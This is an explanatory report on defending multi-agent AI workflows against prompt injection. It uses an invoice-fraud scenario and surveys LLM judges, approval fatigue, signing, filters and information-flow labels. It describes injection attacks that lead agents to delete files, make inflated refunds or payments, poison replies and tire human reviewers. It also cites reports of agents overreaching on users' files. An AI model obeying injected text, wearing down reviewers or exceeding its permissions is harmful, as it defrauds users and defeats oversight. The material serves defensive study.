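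Google already offers a simpler judge than the one in Beyond Zero. Its semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, use a language model as the judge at the policy decision point. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that a gateway intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes and sends it to the judge, which checks it against the user's request and against company rules written in plain English. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the call with a refusal.

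*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of a planning document with hidden text telling a finance agent to delete draft forecasts. Google's judge blocks the deletion because the user did not ask for it. The judge also reads the conversation history, which gives it more context but may give an attacker more ways to reach it. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run before it starts blocking anything. The product also doesn't check responses that the model sends as it writes them.

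Two research designs let the judge read the evidence but limit its influence. In one, *MetaPermit* (2026), a language model answers narrow questions, such as whether a tool call matches the user's request, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a verdict. Decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a model that gave the verdict directly, and an auditor can see which answer led to a refusal. A misled model could still give the wrong answer.

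*TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model score the possible decisions using only the policy and other trusted information. The evidence can then change those scores only up to a limit. In a test on authorisation rules, the design withstood all 32 attacks in about 96% of cases, compared with 81% for the best alternative. At least one attack worked in the other 4% or so, and the set of attacks was fixed in advance.

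### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Even an accurate judge causes a lot of interruptions if it checks everything. Suppose a company's agents and staff take ten million actions a day, and the judge wrongly challenges 0.1% of them. That makes

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

unnecessary challenges a day. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, use the same figures to explain why a security team would soon start ignoring such alerts.

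Attacks are rare, so nearly all the challenges would be false alarms. If 100 of the ten million actions were harmful and the judge caught 90 of them, fewer than 1% of the challenges would involve a harmful action, and a reviewer who approved every challenged action without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time.

Google has used Facade since 2018 to detect employees misusing their access, and the system shows what reducing false alarms requires. In a test, 15 employees played attackers and produced about 1,000 suspicious events among the company's normal activity. The table applies several false-alarm rates to ten million actions a day.

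| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40,000 | Anthropic's judge on ordinary coding actions |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | The example above |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | Facade, when it found events from attacks on three of the four targets |
| 0.0003% | 30 | Facade, when it found only the most suspicious event |

Facade achieves its low false-alarm rate by missing most attack events. Detecting one event is often enough, because it can start an investigation that uncovers the rest. Google also used Facade to rank people by their activity over a week. With ten investigations a day, this ranking identified three or four of the 15 attackers. Facade can't detect malicious actions that look like a person's everyday work, and it does not cover AI agents, because it relies on information such as whom people meet and who reviews their code.

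The burden also depends on who has to deal with the false alarms. Ten thousand a day would overwhelm a small security team, but spread over 100,000 employees they would come to one per person every ten days. Beyond Zero makes the total more manageable by sending most challenges to the people whose requests caused them, although managers and document owners would have to handle some. After a false alarm in Anthropic's auto mode, the agent usually just looks for a safer way to do the task. The system calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

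False alarms are more likely to interrupt long workflows than single requests. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, a task with 200 separately checked actions has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999^200), assuming the errors are independent. If a person must review each alarm before the task can continue, almost one such task in five will stall.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests by reflex. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic found stronger evidence in a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks, in which it replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused that command only 13.6% of the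 time, while the automatic judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic mode. But other studies also found problems with relying on user approval. In a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they were shown, depending on how the system chose which actions to show them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.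 In 31, the request had too little information for the user to judge the action, for instance a script's name but not what the script would do.

Asking for approval more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this with a model of a reviewer who tires, reading five requests carefully but approving the three-hundredth by habit. The paper did not test people, but Anthropic's study found the same kind of decline. An attacker could exploit this decline by triggering a long series of harmless requests before the harmful one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them reassuring summaries.

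Approval without reading is a particular problem for Beyond Zero, because a completed challenge can lead the system to treat a real risk as a false alarm and relax a containment. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval is not evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future.

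People do seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of that difference must come from users who wanted a different plan rather than from safety concerns, but it still suggests that users read plans more closely. In the invoice system, the employee could review one list of the week's payments, with any account that differs from the register marked.

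### The $10,000 refund

Some limits can be enforced without an AI judge or a person. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, August 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that handles returns for a shop. The agent reads a customer's request, writes a short program to calculate the refund, records the refund in a database and sends a receipt. The attacker is a customer with a $149 order who instructs the agent to refund $10,000 and to run code that would reveal the server's secret settings.

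An instruction telling the model never to refund more than the order total would not be reliable, because the attacker's message might override it. Saboo and Dong assume that the attack on the model succeeds and place three protections outside it:

- Each agent signs its database entries with its own key, and the database rejects entries without a valid signature.
- The agent's code runs in a sandbox with no network connection and strict limits on memory and time.
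- A gateway applies fixed rules to incoming messages and to the agent's actions, including a limit on the refund.

Each protection deals with a different part of the attack. The sandbox stops the code from accessing the server's secrets or sending anything out. The signature reveals whether anyone later changes a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database. But a hijacked agent that requested $10,000 in the first place would sign that entry with its genuine key, so only the gateway's limit can prevent such a request.

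The sample rules are too crude for real use. One checks for phrases typical of attacks, which an attacker could reword. The refund rule checks only whether the database command contains the text "149.00", so it would reject correct refunds for orders of any other value. A working version would look up the order and refuse any refund above its total. Saboo and Dong give no success rates. Their demonstration has one agent and an attacker who writes to it directly, so it doesn't test a multi-agent workflow.

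The same principle applies to the invoice system, however, where a similar limit would make the bank connection refuse payments to any account missing from the supplier register. This rule would produce few false alarms, mostly when a supplier had really changed banks, and a person should review those cases.

In a September follow-up, Google added its semantic governance policies and a detector for attacks spread over several messages, to cover cases that fixed rules miss. A fixed rule needs a trusted value to check against. The shop has a trusted value for the order's price but not for the parcel's condition, so a customer who falsely reports damage can still get $149 back.

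## Can text from outside be kept from steering a workflow?

When a company has no trusted value to check a request against, it needs another way to limit what outside text can do. It can filter out harmful text, or it can build the workflow so that outside text cannot choose a privileged action, whatever it contains. Filters are easier to add to an existing system, but some attacks get through. The second approach gives firmer guarantees, but agents complete fewer tasks.

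### Four defences against 14 attacks

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured the combined effect of several defences. They built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator coordinates a retrieval agent that reads company filings, a code agent that runs calculations, an analysis agent, a compliance agent that checks results against regulations, and an output agent. The attacker controls some of the content the agents read but none of the agents. An attack succeeds if an agent acts outside its permitted role, for example by leaking data or skipping a compliance check.

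The researchers made 50 attempts with each of 14 types of attack, in four categories:

- Direct injection (three types) comes through the user's input.
- Indirect injection (four types) arrives in documents, tool results or tool descriptions.
- Inter-agent injection (four types) travels in messages between agents.
- Cascading injection (three types) corrupts the orchestrator's coordination, for instance so that it sends a sensitive task to an agent without the right safeguards.

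At first, the agents had only written instructions to reject unauthorised requests, and 31.2% of attempts succeeded. Paul and Nandy then added four defences:

- Message signing gives each message a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Recipients set aside unsigned messages.
- Boundary filters check the format and length of every message that enters or leaves an agent. A small classifier also looks for instructions in text that should contain only data.
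- Role-limited tools restrict each agent at a gateway outside the model. A hijacked retrieval agent still cannot run code.
- Anomaly detection compares the traffic with a map of which agents normally contact each other and in what order.

The table shows the attack success rate in each category.

| Defence | Direct | Indirect | Inter-agent | Cascading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
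| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each defence used alone had almost no effect on at least one category. Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2% with all four combined. Signing adds 3 milliseconds to each message and filtering adds 12, so a 15-message workflow that originally took 4.8 seconds takes 225 milliseconds (4.7%) longer. Anomaly detection runs alongside the workflow, so it adds no delay but may raise an alarm only after a payment has gone through.

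The exact figures are less reliable than they look. The tests used three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among them for each attack, so the starting rates are probably too high for current models. They reworked attacks that failed against the written instructions but did not adapt them to the four defences. They also do not report how many legitimate tasks the protected system completed.

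Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Weighting each category by its number of attack types gives an average of 3.2% for the bottom row of the table, not 4.2%. A rate of 1.2% is impossible in 200 attempts, because two successes would be 1.0% and three would be 1.5%. The paper explains neither discrepancy.

### A misled agent signs its own messages

The most doubtful result is that signing messages cut inter-agent injection from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy attribute the drop to the attacker's inability to forge a valid signature. That holds for an attacker who inserts a message from outside. But in response poisoning, one of their attacks, a compromised agent puts the attacker's instructions in its own reply. The agent has its own key and would sign that reply as usual, just as the intake agent would sign its report about the false notice. The result would make sense if the researchers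 inserted the poisoned messages without a key, but they do not describe how they inserted them.

The arithmetic raises the same doubt. Paul and Nandy credit signing with stopping three of the four inter-agent attacks. In the fourth, an agent sends replies so long that they push the recipient's own instructions out of the text its model can process. This attack succeeded 28% of the time without signing. Even if signing stopped the other three completely, the average for the category would be

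28% ÷ 4 = 7%

which is more than twice the reported rate. The 31% and 2.8% are also the acceptance rates used earlier to estimate how a compromise spreads. At 7%, an agent with four contacts would compromise 0.28 others on average, so the compromise would still die out. But if misled agents simply sign the attacker's text, the rate could stay close to 31%, where each compromised agent compromises more than one other.

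A signature verifies who sent a message but not where its content came from, so a secure workflow also needs provenance. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes combining the two by labeling content with its verified source. The label stays with the content in the recipient's memory and carries over to anything derived from it, and the agent checks the label before taking a protected action.

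In Paul and Nandy's design, each message carries a provenance record that lists the agents that contributed to it, but recipients reject only unsigned messages. To stop the false notice, the design would also have to include the stranger's email in that record and enforce a rule that text from the email can't decide a payment.

### Filters, anomaly detection and trust scores

Boundary filters can catch malicious text no matter who signed it, but Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages. In a workflow with 15 harmless messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 30% (1 − 0.977^15), assuming the errors are independent. Because the classifier looks for instructions, it could also miss false records like those Wang and Mannby used.

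Anomaly detection has a better chance against the attack on the invoice system. The orchestrator normally consults the records agent before requesting a payment, so a request without that step would stand out. The detector would be less useful if the attacker changed the content of the messages but not their order.

Another approach scores how trustworthy each message is. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) look for six faults: factual errors, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing. They use a model's attention, which determines how much weight the model gives to each word. Different faults produced different patterns of attention, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise each fault. The system drops any message that scores too high for a fault. If the factual score is uncertain, a second model searches the web.

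In tests on teams of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the scores flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages and about 7% to 10% of messages in runs without an attack. On physics questions in a complete network, using the scores cut the success rate of a message-interception attack from 94.6% to 23.5%.

The system also removes an agent if more than 80% of its recent messages are flagged. This rule removed every malicious agent in the tests and no honest ones, but the malicious agents misbehaved persistently. An intake agent that passed on one false notice among many accurate reports would stay far below 80%.

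None of the six scores measures where a message came from. The notice that the supplier register is offline is relevant, clear and well written, and a web search cannot establish whether it is true.

### Fifty attempts at 4.2%

An attacker who can email the invoices mailbox can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

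1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 4.2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% at the 17th attempt and reaches 88% after 50. At 3.2%, the average calculated from the table, it is still 80% after 50 attempts.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because the same text may fail again for the same reason, and a company that notices the first few attempts can block the sender. But attackers who study a filter and adapt their text to it generally succeed much more often than a fixed set of attacks does. A low success rate helps defenders when each attempt is expensive or risky for the attacker, but emails cost almost nothing to send, and one false payment may be enough.

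*AutoDojo* (2026) argues that filters are weak because they rely on the surface form of text. It makes the same criticism of methods that mark untrusted text for the model, such as Lee and Tiwari's tagging. Filters and marking both make it harder to pass off text as a legitimate instruction, but the model still has to interpret what it reads. The alternative is to restrict what an agent may do after reading untrusted text.

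### Plans made before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, base their designs on one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer this with current language models, so their designs deliberately limit the tasks an agent can do. They describe six:

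- In the action-selector design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and the system allows no others.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Another component combines the answers.
- The dual-model design splits the work as CaMeL does, between a planning model and a reading model without tools. The reading model's results go into variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing what they contain.
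- In code-then-execute, the planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data.
- In context minimisation, the system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer, so that malicious text in the request cannot affect the answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an assistant that finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. If one model did everything, instructions in a malicious file could lead it to send other files to the attacker. With a separate model for each file, the attacker can at most get the malicious file counted as an invoice.

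Fixing the plan in advance does not protect the values it uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. Text in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but it cannot add a step or change the address, because those come from the user's request. Dongol's example of the changed payee shows the same weakness.

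CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also protects the values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule written in code checks the tool, the values and their records, then allows or refuses the call. An attacker who misleads the reading model can therefore change a value but cannot remove the record of its source.

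CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, so a plan may run for a long time before a rule stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. One sample rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from an untrusted source. Other rules can require one step to come before another, such as a register check before every payment. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT only approximates how loops behave, so it may reject some safe plans.

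### Labels that follow the data

A fixed plan does not suit tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as checking emails for meeting requests and adding any to the calendar. The agent also has to distinguish instructions from data, and trusted data from untrusted data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that leading defences stopped almost all planted instructions but let through up to 50% of attacks that disguised false data as trusted data.

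Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and restricting where it can go or what it can affect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that text can be unsafe because of what it influences as well as what it contains. For example, a notice that a supplier has changed banks is harmless in an archive but dangerous if an agent uses it to choose where to send a payment.

FIDES, the Microsoft design that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes, gives each value two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines values x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

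readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Fixed rules check the labels before each tool call. One rule allows a privileged action only if the agent used trusted data alone to choose the action and any values that matter. Another lets the agent send information only to people who are permitted to read it.

Applied simply, these rules would leave the agent stranded after it had read one untrusted email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables that the planning model cannot see. In the calendar example:

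1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES puts their text in a variable.
2. A separate model with no tools reads the text and answers whether it contains a meeting request. It can answer only yes or no.
3. The planning model sees that answer. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, so the rules can allow it to affect the plan.
4. If the answer is yes, the separate model puts the date, time and participants into another variable.
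5. The planning model passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker can still create a false meeting, but cannot make the agent delete a file or forward the mailbox. FIDES provides a weaker guarantee than non-interference because it tracks data that moves directly from one place to another and ignores what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions.

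Two designs from 2026 extend labels to agents that write programs or use a computer's command line. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its actions in Haskell, a programming language that lets programmers state in advance what kinds of effect a program may have. Before a program runs, a checker rejects it if it goes beyond its permitted effects. If the agent reads untrusted data, its privileges fall to the level of the data's source. Any agents it calls work under the same limits or stricter ones.

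The effects of a command are harder to predict, because one command can start many other programs. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and websites the command reads. It holds back file changes until it has checked them against the labels, and blocks outgoing requests that break a rule. If something needs approval, the user sees the changes the command would make, which are easier to judge than the command itself.

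### Labels across agents and over time

Labels protect a multi-agent workflow only if they survive each handover. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' Slack example, every agent was well protected, but the text lost its "untrusted" label on the way from one to the next. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with FORGE, a monitor outside the agents. It records every message, tool call and result as an event in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. An event is tainted if

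- it comes from an untrusted source, or
- it depends on a tainted event.

By applying the second condition repeatedly, the monitor can trace the attacker's text through any number of agents. In the invoice attack, the email taints the intake agent's report, the report taints the orchestrator's request, and the request taints the payment, even though the payments agent never read the email. The monitor can then use a fixed rule to block the payment. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which an agent that has taken in unfiltered outside text cannot use sensitive tools, either directly or through a trusted agent.

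FORGE's guarantee holds only if every privileged action passes through the monitor and the graph includes every influence that matters. In customer-service tests, the monitor typically took less than a millisecond to make each decision.

Untrusted text can also lose its label when it stays in memory between runs. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the intake agent had saved a stranger's claim in the shared notes, the claim would no longer be marked as untrusted in later runs. MemLineage keeps the label with each memory entry, and Flowsh stores labels with files. In *Kairos* (2026), anything an agent writes inherits the labels of everything it read beforehand.

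That last rule is crude, but a precise one is not yet possible. *Kairos* describes tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem. When a model writes a report after reading ten emails, no monitor can reliably determine which emails affected which sentence, so the safe assumption is that every email affected every sentence. Cai and Wen (2026) try to be more precise in *Ghost in the Agent* by tracing paraphrases and influence on decisions as well as copied text. Their tool detected these flows better than FIDES in a test with 400 scenarios. However, it analyses an agent's records afterwards, so it can help investigators but cannot stop an action such as a payment.

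Some designs have a language model assign the labels. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful requests that a workflow splits into innocent-looking parts. For example, one agent reads a password, another rewrites the text and a third emails it to an outsider. A model labels each part, for instance as access to credentials or an external message, and fixed rules block forbidden combinations before the final step. This cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, but the rate rose to between 19% and 32% when the researchers wrapped the requests in known techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. An attacker who misleads the labelling model can get past the rules.

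### The cost in completed tasks

Three of the four designs in the table were tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks with planted attacks. Dai and colleagues used four other sets of tests. The tests differ too much to compare rows, but each row shows what one design gained and lost.

| Source | Successful attacks without and with the design | Tasks completed without and with the design |
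|---|---|---|
| *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* | 152 and 0 | 98.8% and 52.5% in banking; 75.0% and 59.0% in office work |
| Zhou and colleagues | 16–42% and 0% | 67–76% and 40–48% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% and 0.9% | 83.7% and 62.5% |
| Dai and colleagues | 69.3% and 12.7% | About 95% and 91% |

The designs that stopped the most attacks also caused the largest drops in completed tasks. For FIDES, the drop was largest where the plan had to depend on outside text, as it did in 44% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES's rules forbid. Other failures occurred because the model, GPT-4o, used the variables badly. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

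The wording of the rules also affects how many tasks agents can complete. Palumbo and colleagues found that a standard information-flow policy stopped about as many attacks as their own rules but let agents complete only 33.2% of tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe. It adds that many existing methods are too slow for agents that have to respond quickly.

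FIDES also had an advantage that a company would not have, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has to label fields without knowing where an attacker will put the text, and an attack could get through any field the company wrongly marked as trusted.

The benefit of the rules is harder to see with current models. Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Without the rules, all four resisted all 105 ready-made attacks, so on that test the rules would only have reduced the number of completed tasks. The researchers therefore simulated a successful attack by making compromised agents carry out the attacker's instructions. In these simulations, shown in the table, up to 42% of attacks succeeded without the rules and none succeeded with them. The case for accepting fewer completed tasks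 depends on the chance that somebody will find a text that works on the company's model, and on how much damage it could do.

Labels can also save work by reducing requests for approval, and people should be more likely to read the requests that remain. Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a loose sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on command-line tasks, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. None of 19 attacks succeeded, even when the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

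### A fixed plan for the invoices

In the invoice system, the employee's request and the company's own records are trusted, and everything in the mailbox is untrusted. The obvious plan is to read each bill, look up the supplier in the register and pay the account listed there. FIDES's strict labelling would block every such payment, because the supplier's name came from an email and the account number found by searching for that name would also count as untrusted.

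The company can avoid this by starting from its own orders:

1. Before any agent opens an email, the orchestrator writes the plan as a short program, and ordinary software runs it.
2. The records agent lists the unpaid orders, with the supplier, agreed amount and registered account number for each. All of these values are trusted.
3. For each order, the intake agent checks whether a bill for that amount has arrived. It can answer only yes or no.
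4. If the answer is yes, the program sends the payments agent the amount and account number from the company's records, and marks the order as paid.
5. The bank connection refuses any payment whose amount or account number lacks a trusted label.
6. Bills that match no order go to the accounts employee.

Suppose the attacker now sends the €4,200 bill in the cleaning firm's name and claims that the register is offline and the firm has a new account. The intake agent may treat all of this as true, but it can't pass the claims on because its answer is only one bit. No step uses the email's account number or lets the program skip the register. If the register really is offline, the second step fails and the program makes no payment.

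The attacker can still influence that one bit. If the cleaning firm has an unpaid order for €4,200, then with a false yes the workflow pays the real firm, possibly before it has done the work, and with a false no the payment is delayed. Sending more emails does not make a payment to the attacker's account more likely, provided that the labels are correct and the bank connection enforces the rule.

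Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that separately protected agents can still form an insecure system. Their proof does not rule out keeping outside text from steering this workflow, because it assumes that users can ask an agent to combine its tools freely, and this workflow does only one job. The intake agent could still pass on the false notice through the shared notes, so it must also lose access to them, or its entries must keep their untrusted label.

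This makes the workflow less flexible. An electricity bill that changes every month won't match an order for a fixed amount, and when a supplier really has changed banks, a person must update the register. The more such bills a company receives, the less work the agents save. An attacker can also exploit these bills, because the employee who handles them may believe the same false notice. The employee should therefore not be able to change the register based on the email alone.
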